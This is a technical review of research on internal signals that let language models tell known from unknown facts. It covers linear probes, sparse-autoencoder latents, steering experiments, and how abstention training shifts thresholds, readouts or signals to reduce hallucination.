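# Internal signals of knowing and not knowing in language models, before and after abstention training

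## What the signals are, and three things abstention training could change

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time, using the probabilities it computes for what comes next. Most of what it can state about the world comes from the very large quantities of text it was trained on, and its factual knowledge is uneven. It will usually give the correct birthplace for a famous basketball player. For an obscure player, it may give the correct city, reply that it does not know, or name a plausible city that is wrong. Researchers call the invented answer a hallucination and the admission of ignorance an abstention. Abstention differs from refusing a harmful request, where the model may be able to give the answer but withholds it for safety reasons.

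When a language model processes a question, the numbers it computes internally form patterns that differ depending on whether it can answer correctly. These patterns are called knowledge-awareness signals, though the term does not imply consciousness. They help determine whether the model answers, abstains or makes up an answer.

Abstention training is any later training that teaches a model to abstain on questions it would get wrong. It can cut hallucinations sharply, but its effect inside the model is less settled. It might make the internal signal better at separating questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong, or it might leave the signal unchanged and change only how the signal affects the reply. The difference matters in practice because a model that only becomes more reluctant to answer loses some right answers along with the errors it avoids, and the quality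 of the existing signal limits how favorable that tradeoff can be.

### Reading a model's activations

A model splits a question into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of several dozen layers. At every layer it holds a list of numbers, often thousands, for each token. These numbers are the activations. Each layer computes something from a token's list and adds the result back in, and the list updated this way from layer to layer is the token's residual stream. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes the residual stream as a shared communication channel.

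Information also moves along the question. The activations at one token can draw on those at earlier tokens but never later ones, and the model generates its reply from the last token after the final layer (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*). Whatever the middle layers compute about a name early in the question therefore has to reach the end of the prompt before it can affect the reply. The readout is the part of the computation that turns the internal signal into the choice to answer or abstain.

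A linear probe is the simplest tool for finding such a signal. It takes the activations *h* at one layer and one token, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results and a constant. The sigmoid function σ then converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1, giving σ(*w*·*h* + *b*). Researchers set the weights by fitting the probe to many questions with known outcomes. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) fitted one to 10,000 trivia questions, labeling each by whether the model succeeded or failed. One version of their probe used the activations at the last token of the question, before the model had generated any of its answer. Researchers keep the probe simple because a more elaborate classifier might compute the label itself instead of detecting it in the activations.

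Researchers commonly evaluate a probe by its AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen known question scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. It depends only on the order of the scores, so changing how high a score must be before the model answers does not affect it.

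A high AUROC shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution about drawing conclusions from such presence in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A probe may also succeed by picking up on the wording of the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe on the activations with classifiers that used only features of the prompt. In predicting whether the model would refuse or invent an answer, the probe beat a classifier based on word counts by 7.4 percentage points. In predicting correctness, it beat the best prompt-only classifier by about 3 points or less, which is within the noise. One reason to expect this gap is that the model's late layers compute the refusal, so they must contain a trace of it, whereas correctness is a relation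 between the reply and the world that the model need not represent.

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to search activations without choosing a label beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a list of activations as a much longer list in which nearly all entries are zero, then rebuilds the original from the few nonzero entries. Each entry in the long list is called a latent, and each latent has a direction in the space of activations. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for interventions on models, gives the usual form, in which an encoder produces the long list and a decoder rebuilds the original from it. Many latents have a readable meaning, such as a topic or a tone, but researchers have to check each one.

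Steering tests whether a direction affects a model's behaviour. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the residual stream while the model runs, so that *x* becomes *x* + α*d*, and checks whether its replies change. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes this as one of the most direct ways to tell whether a feature causes a behaviour or only accompanies it. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found latents for recognised and unrecognised names in a base model, and steering along the same directions changed refusals in its chat version.

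### Base models and post-trained models

A base model has been through only pretraining, in which it learns to continue text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, usually in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example dialogues. Later stages train it to give replies that people or other AI systems prefer. Laubrock describes an influential view that post-training adds little knowledge and mainly teaches format and style. If this view holds for abstention, the knowledge-awareness signal should exist before post-training and survive it largely unchanged.

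Studies of abstention training seldom start from a base model. An and colleagues call their starting point "the base LLM", yet one of their two models is Llama3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained. Such a model may already have been trained to abstain. Ferrando and colleagues note that Google's technical report on Gemma 2 mentions training data that encourage refusals to reduce hallucinations. Comparing a base model with its chat version therefore captures the effects of all post-training at once, while comparing a chat model before and after abstention training can miss the effects of any such training its developer had already done.

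### The two recipes

In the supervised method, researchers ask the starting model a large set of questions and grade its answers. They use the correct answer as the training target for questions the model got right, and "I don't know" for those it got wrong. They then fine-tune the model to raise the probability of each word in the target replies. R-Tuning (2024), which later studies often use for comparison, does this without further filtering.

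The weak point is the grading. Grading a single reply counts lucky guesses as known questions and badly formatted right answers as unknown ones, so the model is trained on contradictory examples near the border between the two. An and colleagues blame this noise for models that abstain too much or go on hallucinating. To reduce it, they fine-tune on only the quarter of the questions that lie farthest from the probe's dividing line. A stricter variant of R-Tuning samples ten answers per question and keeps only the questions where all ten are right or all ten are wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* that the labels also go out of date, because they describe the model as it was when the researchers collected them.

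Reinforcement learning needs no prepared targets. The model generates several replies to each question, a grader scores them, and training makes the better-scoring replies more probable. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) gives a score of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for "I don't know". Each run has 120 steps of 32 questions, with eight sampled replies per question, and a penalty keeps the model close to its original version. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, answering scores *p* on average and abstaining always scores 0.5, so answering has the higher expected score only when *p* exceeds 0.5.

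TruthRL, another common point of comparison, gives a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. An answer with probability *p* of being right therefore has an expected reward of 2*p* − 1, from which *TIAR* (2026) derives the same break-even point of one half. If the abstention reward is *r* instead of 0, the break-even point moves to (1 + *r*)/2. With *r* = 0.5, a model that maximised its expected reward would answer only when it had at least a 75% chance of being right.

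Trained models follow this arithmetic loosely. When Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. By contrast, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that on multiple-choice medical questions, a small Granite model almost never abstained at a reward of −0.5 but always abstained at 0.3. *KARL* (2026) explains how a model can start to collapse into always abstaining. When none of the sampled replies to a hard question is right, "I don't know" is the best reply in the group, and early in training the model learns about abstention mostly from such groups.

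*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a more generous scheme that gives a score of 1 for either a right answer or an abstention. Abstaining therefore never scores lower than answering, so the reward alone would permit a model to abstain on everything. The trained model, Qwen3-8B, abstained on 55.2% of one question set, mainly where it would otherwise have been wrong. The paper attributes this restraint to the pressure to change the model's original behaviour as little as possible.

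The loss in the supervised recipe and the reward in reinforcement learning both depend only on the words of the reply. Neither contains a term for the knowledge-awareness signal, so any change in the signal is a by-product of training.

### Three accounts and one set of counts

We can picture the signal as a single number for each question, higher for questions the model can answer. The readout compares this number with a threshold, and the model answers above the threshold and abstains below it. Abstention training could change this in three ways. A threshold shift raises the threshold, so the model abstains more often, but the signal and its ranking of questions stay the same. Readout improvement makes the choice to abstain follow the signal more closely, without changing the signal. Signal sharpening changes the activations themselves, so that known and unknown questions lie further apart.

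Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions, and its signal follows a normal curve with standard deviation 1, centred on 1.5 for the known questions and 0 for the unknown ones. The AUROC is then about 0.86. If the model answers whenever the signal is above −1, it gives about 60 right answers and 34 wrong ones. Raising the threshold to 0.75 gives about 46 right and 9 wrong. This removes nearly three quarters of the hallucinations but also loses 13 or 14 right answers, and the AUROC is unchanged. Now suppose instead that training sharpens the signal, moving the centre for known questions to 3 while the centre for unknown ones stays at 0. With a threshold of 1.5, the model gives about 56 right answers and 3 wrong ones, and the AUROC is about 0.98.

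To model readout improvement, we keep the original signal but make the choice to answer depend on a noisier copy of it. The noise raises the spread from 1 to 2, which lowers the copy's AUROC to about 0.70, while a probe on the original signal would still reach 0.86. With a low cut, at −2.3, the model gives about 58 right and 35 wrong answers. With a higher cut that lets through 55 answers, it gives about 40 right and 15 wrong. If training also removes the noise, so that the choice follows the original signal, 55 answers include 46 right and 9 wrong.

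| State of the model | Right answers | Wrong answers | AUROC of the internal signal | AUROC of the quantity that governs the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean readout, before training | 60 | 34 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Clean readout, after a threshold shift | 46 | 9 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Clean readout, after signal sharpening and a new cut | 56 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Noisy readout, before training | 58 | 35 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
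| Noisy readout, after a threshold shift | 40 | 15 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Noisy readout, after readout improvement and a new cut | 46 | 9 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The numbers are plausible for current small models. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 5,000 trivia questions. The score was the average log-probability each model gave its own answer, which comes from the output rather than a probe, and its AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.85. Normal curves fitted the data well, but three of the four models had unequal spreads for known and unknown questions, so assuming equal spreads is a simplification.

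The table shows why a fall in hallucinations is weak evidence about what training changed. One model goes from 34 wrong answers to 9 through a threshold shift alone, while another goes from 35 to 9 because its readout improved and its threshold moved. Before training, both answer about 93 questions in 100. The model with the clean readout gets two more right and one fewer wrong, a difference that would be lost in the sampling noise of any ordinary test. When a model answers almost everything, its results reveal little about how well it could choose which questions to answer. Zhang and colleagues observe that even withholding answers at random lowers the hallucination rate, without improving any decision about when to answer. In the example, abstaining on a random half of the questions reduces the wrong answers from 34 to 17 and the right ones from 60 to 30.

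Zhang and colleagues therefore compare models at matched coverage, the same share of questions answered. In that comparison, the improved readout gives 9 wrong answers out of 55, and the noisy one gives 15. Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, also separates a better readout from a shifted threshold, but without matching coverage. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory's two quantities for decisions on whether to act. To adapt them to abstention, let *H* be the share of known questions that the model answers and *F* the share of unknown questions that it answers, and let *z* convert a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and the criterion is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]. In the example with the clean readout, the threshold shift moves *c* from −1.75 to 0 while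 *d′* stays at 1.5.

Some changes in practice affect mainly the criterion. *AgentAbstain* (2026) compared two generations of DeepSeek models on tasks where an AI agent should sometimes decline to act. Sensitivity barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.32, while the criterion rose from 0.49 to 0.76, which on that paper's scale means a stronger lean towards acting. Dong and colleagues deliberately produced such shifts by steering models that had to judge whether a tool would help, then training each model to imitate its own steered copy. The criterion shifted, with no significant change in sensitivity. Training on correct labels also raised sensitivity, so fine-tuning can do more than shift the criterion.

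Behaviour alone cannot distinguish readout improvement from signal sharpening, because both raise *d′*. In the earlier example, the model with the noisy readout went from a *d′* of 0.75 to 1.5 when the noise disappeared. A model with a perfect readout and a weak signal would show the same rise if training moved the centre of its known questions from 0.75 to 1.5. With suitable cuts, it would give 58 right and 35 wrong answers before training and 46 right and 9 wrong afterwards, the same counts as the first model. The two models differ only in their activations, where the signal's AUROC stays at 0.86 in the first but rises from 0.70 to 0.86 in the second. A probe run before and after training could detect this difference.

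Outside abstention, Laubrock found a case where post-training mainly changed the readout. Probes for whether statements were true, with and without negation, scored at or near the maximum in every model, including the base models. Several base models still failed to use this information in their answers, and post-training fixed this. Post-training can also make the readout worse, since on average it made models' answers less sensitive when they judged whether a person or an AI had written a text.

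### A fourth possibility: the facts themselves

All three accounts assume that the same 60 questions are known before and after training. But training can change which facts the model can produce, and so which questions count as known. Suppose it raises the number of known questions from 60 to 65 without changing the cut of 0.75 or how well the signal separates known from unknown questions. The model now gives about 50 right answers and 8 wrong ones, compared with 46 and 9 before, although it has become no better at choosing when to abstain.

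Zhang and colleagues use this distinction to split the benefit of abstention training into answering ability (how many wrong answers the training corrects, minus how many correct answers it makes wrong) and distinguishing ability (what share of the withheld answers would have been wrong). TruthRL improved answering ability in all nine of their settings, by an average of 5.07% of the questions answered. Even at matched coverage, errors can therefore fall because the answers improved.

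Yue and Vance test what a trained model can still produce by blocking the words "I don't know" while it generates its reply, which forces it to answer every question. When the graders had access to the right answers, or the judge was a far stronger model, between 1.5 and 2 answers in 100 went from wrong to right during training and between 1.1 and 1.5 went from right to wrong, so the models kept most of their facts. In one case, a strict AI judge had taught a model to refuse nearly all the questions about capitals of former states that it used to answer, but with the block on, it got 94% of the refused capitals right. Other runs damaged the models' ability to answer correctly. Four of six runs with one model on one question set ended in abstention on everything, and under the block those four models were right on 4% of new questions, compared with 26% for the untrained model.

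A shift in the labels also distorts measurements of the signal. In the example with 65 known questions, suppose a tester keeps the labels from before training and the five newly known questions now score like the other known ones. Those five still count as unknown, so the measured AUROC drops from 0.86 to about 0.81, even though the signal separates what the model can and cannot answer as well as before. To avoid this, the tester has to label the questions again after training, with abstention blocked.

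## Intervention experiments: features that detect known names and govern refusal

Interventions such as steering test whether a model's replies depend on its knowledge-awareness signal. Two studies used them to trace abstention to name recognition. Ferrando and colleagues worked on small open models, while Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their results are the main evidence for the idea that post-training gave an existing recognition signal a new use. Experiments published in 2026 confirmed that the signal exists, but single latents had far less influence in them at the strengths they reach on ordinary questions.

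### Finding latents that recognise names

Ferrando and colleagues took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, along with attributes such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They had the base versions of Gemma 2, an open model family from Google, complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They accept that this rule mislabels some entities, because a model can guess a country or a genre without recognising the name, and can recognise a film without recalling the attributes they checked.

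Next they recorded the activations at the last token of each name, where earlier research had found that models gather information about it. They split these activations into latents with Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on every layer of the Gemma 2 base models. For each latent they computed *f*(known), the share of known entities that activate it, and *f*(unknown), the share of unknown entities that do. The separation score is the difference between the two:

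*s*(known) = *f*(known) − *f*(unknown)  and  *s*(unknown) = *f*(unknown) − *f*(known)

A latent that is active on 80% of known names and 5% of unknown ones has an *s*(known) of 0.75. The score does not depend on how strongly the latent is active. To find latents that work for names in general, the researchers compared each latent's lowest score across the four entity types and picked the latent with the highest one. They would therefore pick a latent scoring 0.5 for all four types over one scoring 0.9 for films but 0.2 for cities. They also excluded latents that are active on more than 2% of random tokens in ordinary text.

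In Gemma 2 2B, the 2-billion-parameter version, the scores peaked at about layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. The best latent for known names is in layer 13 and is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men". The best latent for unknown names is in layer 15 and is active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the altered title "20 Angry Men".

A further check used the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, 53% of the titles activated the unknown-name latent and 6% activated the known-name latent. This is the expected pattern, but the unknown-name latent did not activate on almost half the titles. Some titles may also have appeared in the training data, as the researchers note. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 76% and 13.4%. Because obscure names are harder to predict, the researchers also considered whether the latents merely respond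 to improbable tokens. On ordinary text, the correlation between a latent's activity and the probability of the token was never above 0.07.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, later tested the same two latents on 800 held-out entities. The known-name latent had an AUROC of 0.874 and the unknown-name latent had 0.745, both well above chance. Neither latent alone cleanly separates known from unknown entities.

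### Steering the chat model

To test the latents in the chat model, Ferrando and colleagues turned the sentences into questions. They counted a reply as an abstention if it contained any of a list of stock phrases, such as a statement that the model has no access to real-time information. The main test used 100 questions about unknown entities. For each question, they added a latent's direction to the residual stream at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's message.

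Without steering, Gemma 2 2B abstained on some of the questions. Steering with the unknown-name latent made it abstain on almost all of them, for all four entity types, and also on a question about a famous basketball player. Steering with the known-name latent lowered the abstention rate slightly. When asked about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, the model abstained without steering but invented an answer when steered with the known-name latent. As a control, the researchers steered with 10 random latents at the same layer and strength, because a large enough push in any direction might disrupt the model's behavior.

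They also ran the opposite test, removing the latent's direction *d* from the model. Weight orthogonalisation replaces every weight matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream with *W* − *W d d*ᵀ, so that no component can write along *d*. Abstentions fell sharply. This is better evidence than steering on whether the model needs the direction, because it does not push the activations to unusual values. However, it also removes any other information the model stores along *d*, at every layer and token, and the random-latent control covered only steering.

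The effects were weaker in the larger models, though Gemma 2 9B showed a similar pattern. Llama 3.1 8B already abstained on many questions about unknown names, so the researchers also tested it on known ones. Steering with the unknown-name latent raised its abstention rate and orthogonalisation lowered it, but steering with the known-name latent did not reduce abstention.

Che and Li repeated the Gemma 2 2B experiment on 400 questions, using the lower end of the original range of steering strengths. An AI grader, which they had checked against human labels, judged whether each reply was an abstention. Steering raised the abstention rate from 33.0% to 79.0%. When they applied the original phrase-matching rule to the same replies, the steered rate was 92.3%. Steering therefore does greatly increase abstention, but part of the near-total abstention in the original result comes from the phrase-matching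 rule.

### Effects on the retrieval of facts

The latents also affect how the model looks up facts. In Gemma 2, as in other models, early layers collect information about a name at its last token. Attention heads, the components that copy information between tokens, then carry the requested attribute to the end of the prompt. Ferrando and colleagues located these heads by activation patching, copying activations from a run with a known name into a run with an unknown one and measuring how far the output moved towards the right answer. Two of the most important heads in Gemma 2 2B are in layers 18 and 20. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, the layer 18 head promoted words such as "Clippers" and "Raptors", and the layer 20 head promoted "NBA" and "basketball".

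Both heads pay more attention to known names than to unknown ones. Steering a known name with the unknown-name latent reduced this attention, and steering an unknown name with the known-name latent increased it. The researchers compared each effect with those of 10 random latents, using 100 prompts. The known-name latent raised attention significantly more than the random latent in all 10 comparisons for both Gemma models and in 7 of 10 for Llama. The unknown-name latent lowered it significantly in 9 of 10 comparisons for Gemma 2 2B and all 10 for Llama. For Gemma 2 9B, it did so in only 1 of 10, and the second-best latent did better.

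If the unknown-name signal both encourages abstention and weakens the retrieval of facts, training that strengthened it might also make the model give fewer right answers. This would be hard to distinguish from a loss of knowledge by looking only at the replies.

The latents had a smaller effect when the researchers asked the model directly whether it was sure it knew an entity. Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Steering with the unknown-name latent weakened this tendency for known names, and steering with the known-name latent strengthened it slightly for unknown names.

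### Latents that predict wrong answers

A model can recognise a name without being able to answer a question about it, so Ferrando and colleagues ran a separate search for latents whose activations differ between questions a chat model answers correctly and questions it gets wrong. They excluded questions on which the model abstained, and read the activations after the question but before the first word of the answer. They ranked latents by the *t*-statistic, which is the difference between a latent's average activation on correct and wrong answers, divided by the standard error of that difference. As before, they chose latents that scored well across the entity types.

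In Gemma 2B, which predates Gemma 2 2B, the best latent predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.732. With a threshold tuned on separate data, its F1 score, which balances missed errors against false alarms, was 0.72. The researchers omitted basketball players because the model abstained on nearly all questions about them. On ordinary text, the latent is active where information is missing or undisclosed, such as in a news report on a fire whose cause is under investigation. Gemma 2 9B has similar latents.

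These results are subject to a selection effect. The model had already abstained on some questions, probably including many where its lack of knowledge was clearest, so the remaining errors may be harder to detect than errors in general. The evidence is also correlational, because the researchers measured these latents without steering them. And because they used activations from chat models, the results don't show whether the latents existed before post-training.

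### The default to abstain in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues trained a more readable substitute for the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) neurons, which process each token separately, across all layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The substitute network has 30 million features, which play the same role as latents. For a given prompt, they could then graph how the features affect each other and the reply. Because the graph describes the substitute network, they tested its predictions by changing the features' activity in the real model. They estimate that the method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes.

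Claude 3.5 Haiku does not recognise the name Michael Batkin. When the researchers gave it an unfinished sentence about Batkin's sport without the usual user-assistant formatting, it completed the sentence with "pickleball". When they asked the same thing as a user's question, it apologised and said it could find no definite record of him. In the graph for the start of the apology, features related to sport promote the name of a sport, but a stronger route through a group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology.

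The "can't answer" features receive input directly from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, so the model abstains by default. "Unknown name" features, which also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears, add to this tendency. For the same question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features were weak or inactive. Features specific to Jordan activated "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppressed the default, and the model replied "Basketball".

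The researchers tested this account by activating and suppressing features. Activating the "known answer" and "known entity" features in the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Suppressing the "known answer" features in the Jordan question sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". However, activating the "unknown name" features in the Jordan question did not make the model abstain. The interventions also had to be strong relative to the features' normal activity, and the researchers conclude that they have identified only part of the mechanism.

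The circuit can also fail. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing them substantially made the "can't answer" features more active, and the model eventually abstained. The model abstained without any intervention when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors. None of the "known answer" features were active for Batson, and activating them made the model invent a paper.

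Lindsey and colleagues think the Karpathy error happened because the model recognised the name and wrongly treated this as a sign that it could answer. They leave open whether the circuit reflects deeper awareness of what the model knows or only a plausible guess based on who the question is about.

A simplified equation, which is not in the paper, connects this circuit to the three accounts of abstention training. Let *k* be the activity of the "known answer" features, *b* the default push towards abstention, and *n* all the other influences on the choice, which vary from question to question. The activity of the "can't answer" features is then *a* = *b* − *wk* + *n*, where *w* is the strength of the suppressing connection. If the model abstains whenever *a* exceeds a level *t*, it answers when

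*k* − *n*/*w* > (*b* − *t*)/*w*

Training that raises *b* makes the model abstain more often and changes nothing else, which is a threshold shift. Training that raises *w* shrinks the noise term *n*/*w*, so the choice follows *k* more closely. This is readout improvement, although the threshold also moves unless *b* rises in proportion. Signal sharpening would change *k* itself. In the earlier noisy-readout example, doubling *w* would raise the AUROC of the quantity that governs the reply from 0.70 to about 0.79, while the AUROC of *k* would stay at 0.86.

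The Karpathy example shows the limits of the first two changes. A higher default would have made the model abstain on that question, but also on any other question with similarly weak "known answer" activity, including some it could answer. To distinguish recognising Karpathy from being able to name one of his papers, *k* would have to carry more information about the specific question.

### Steering far beyond the natural range

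Like Anthropic's researchers, Ferrando and colleagues used unusually high steering strengths in their Gemma experiments. Their strengths of 400 to 550 are about twice the length of the activation vector. If the added direction is roughly at right angles to the original activations, the new vector is √5 ≈ 2.2 times as long as the original and points about 63° away from it, and the addition accounts for 80% of the new vector's squared length. Gemma 2 rescales activations before each stage of computation, so the later layers receive an input that is mostly the steering direction.

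Their own examples show how sensitive the replies are to steering strength. They asked Gemma 2 2B for the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player it does not know. Without steering, it answered Berlin. It abstained at strengths of 200, 300 and 400, described him as a professional soccer player at 500, and abstained again at 600. At 700 and above, most replies began with stray characters or fragments of words.

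Che and Li found that the published steering pushes the unknown-name latent to about 118. On 400 questions without any edit, the latent had a median of 4.8 and a maximum of 31.7. They also set the latent to specific values at only the last token of the name. At 15.5, near the top 5% of its natural values, the abstention rate was 38.5%, compared with 37.0% for the unedited model, a difference within the margin of error. At 118, the rate rose to 49.0%.

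Even this 12-point rise is much smaller than the 46-point rise from the full steering method, which also edits the later tokens of the prompt. The two experiments used different samples of questions, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Much of the original effect therefore seems to come from steering the activations at later tokens, close to where the reply begins, rather than from changing how the model represents the name.

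To measure how much of normal abstention the latents account for, Che and Li matched each question about an unknown entity with a similar one about a known entity. In 148 such pairs, Gemma 2 2B abstained 27.7 percentage points more often on the unknown ones. They call this difference the natural contrast, and they used three tests to see how much of it a feature carries:

- Installation copies the feature's value from the unknown question into the known one and measures how far the abstention rate rises.
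- Removal copies the value in the opposite direction and measures how far the abstention rate falls.
- Rescue first edits an earlier layer so that the unknown question looks more like a known one, then restores the feature's original value in the later layer. It measures how much of the lost abstention returns.

The experiments covered the two published latents and a "known–unknown direction", which is the difference between a layer's average activations for known and unknown entities. Unlike a latent, this direction does not depend on an autoencoder. The table gives each result as a fraction. For installation and removal, 1 means that the feature accounts for the whole natural contrast. For rescue, 1 means that restoring the feature reverses the whole effect of the earlier edit.

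| Feature | Model | Natural contrast | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name latent | Gemma 2 2B | 27.7 points | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Known-name latent | Gemma 2 2B | 27.7 points | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |
| Known–unknown direction | Gemma 2 2B | 27.7 points | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Known–unknown direction | Llama 3.1 8B | 44.75 points | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |

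Installing the unknown-name latent's natural value raised the abstention rate by only about 3 points, and none of the four results for the published latents was clearly different from zero. The known–unknown directions had larger effects, but the pattern differed between the two models. In Llama, copying the direction's value from an unknown question into a known one nearly reproduced the abstention rate for unknown questions, but removing the direction made little difference. This could happen if several parts of the model carry the same information, so that no single one is necessary. In Gemma, removing the direction eliminated 61% of the contrast, but installing it supplied only 27%, perhaps because abstention also requires something else.

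The model may still use the latents despite the weak removal effects, because the edits applied to only one token in one layer. In a separate test with a direction that controls whether Gemma refuses when instructed to, removing the direction at one token lowered refusals by about 6 points, while removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. Orthogonalising the model in the original study removed the latent everywhere, which may explain the much larger effect.

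Che and Li tested whether the known-name latent affects accuracy, using 500 pairs of questions that refer to the same thing by a common name and a rare one, such as *Battlefield Play4Free* and *BFP4F*. The common name improved accuracy by 11.2 points and raised the latent's value. Copying the complete activations where the latent is measured from the common-name question into the rare-name question recovered nearly all of the improvement (10.6 points). Copying only the latent's value recovered none of it. The layer therefore contains the information that makes the model more accurate, but this latent does not carry it.

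*Entity-Recognition Feature Steering in Gemma 2 2B*, an informal replication in the base version of the model, had a related problem. It found 4,697 features that are active for Michael Jordan but not for Michael Batkin, and activated them in a sentence about Batkin's sport. At twice their normal strength, the features raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5% and made it the most likely answer. At five times, the probability fell to 1.6%. A set this large probably includes features for basketball itself, so the experiment may have transferred a fact about Jordan rather than a general signal of familiarity. Removing all 4,697 features from the Jordan sentence cut the probability of "basketball" by 30 percentage points, but removing the same number of random features cut it by 29.

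### Detecting an invented name without controlling the reply

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, tested whether the direction that best detects an invented name also makes the model abstain. They gave the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two groups perfectly. One latent in layer 22 was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but amplifying it by up to 50 times did not change how often the model abstained. Steering with the difference between the two groups' average activations made the model invent more answers.

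The researchers built an abstention direction from the model's output weights, which turn the final activations into a score for each possible next token. They averaged the weights for words that tend to open a refusal, such as "No" and "cannot", and subtracted the average for words that tend to open an answer, such as "The" and "Yes". They built a detection direction the same way from cautious and confident opening words. The cosine between the two directions was 0.12, compared with 1 for identical directions and about 0.02 for unrelated ones in a space of this size.

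Many of the invented names look invented, which makes perfect detection less impressive. The Ferrando study used a harder test, in which the unknown entities were real players, films, cities and songs, and the best single latents fell well short of perfect separation. However, Galeone and colleagues found that a single attention head also separated obscure real names from common ones, with an AUROC of 0.993, so the signal does not only reflect how the words look. Steering worked better when they rotated the detection direction by 15° towards the abstention direction. The model then abstained on 73% and 60% of two further sets of questions about invented things, and wrongly abstained on 1.8% of the questions about real ones.

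Other replications had similar results. Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* found a latent for recognised names in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model. Its AUROC was 0.814, compared with 0.887 for a linear probe, and the difference was not statistically significant. According to Che and Li, steering this single latent did not improve calibration, the match between the model's confidence and its accuracy, and removing several latents increased hallucination. By contrast, *Where Confabulation Lives*, by Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, reports that steering with extracted directions linked to inventing facts about unknown entities changed the model's behaviour with little disruption.

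### Did fine-tuning reuse the recognition signal?

Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat fine-tuning "repurposed" a mechanism that already existed in the base model, because latents found with autoencoders trained on the base model still affect abstention in the chat model. There would be little reason to expect this effect if post-training had built a completely new detector along unrelated directions. The result therefore supports the claim that the chat model still has the base model's recognition directions and that its abstention is sensitive to them.

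These experiments do not compare how well the signal separates known from unknown names before and after post-training. The researchers calculated the separation scores only on the base model and ran the abstention experiments only on the chat model. The steering results are compatible with post-training having shifted the threshold for abstaining, improved how the model reads the signal, or sharpened the signal itself. Even if post-training had doubled the distance between known and unknown names along the same direction, adding that direction would still make the model abstain.

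The strength of the steering weakens the inference further. Che and Li point out that pushing the latent to several times its highest natural value may change the reply through computations that ordinary variation in the latent never affects. The chat model would then respond to the direction without normally using it to decide when to abstain. The orthogonalisation result is less vulnerable to this objection, but Ferrando and colleagues did not run the same test with random directions.

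Galeone and colleagues compared a base model with its instruction-tuned version. The cosine between their detection and abstention directions was 0.1200 in one and 0.1197 in the other, and they conclude that pretraining creates the geometry. But they derived both directions from the output weights, so the near-identical values show that instruction tuning barely changed how the model's final activations map to these words. They are weak evidence about the activations in the middle layers, where the recognition latents are. The two word lists also share "I" on the cautious side and "The" on the confident side, which may account for some of the small positive cosine.

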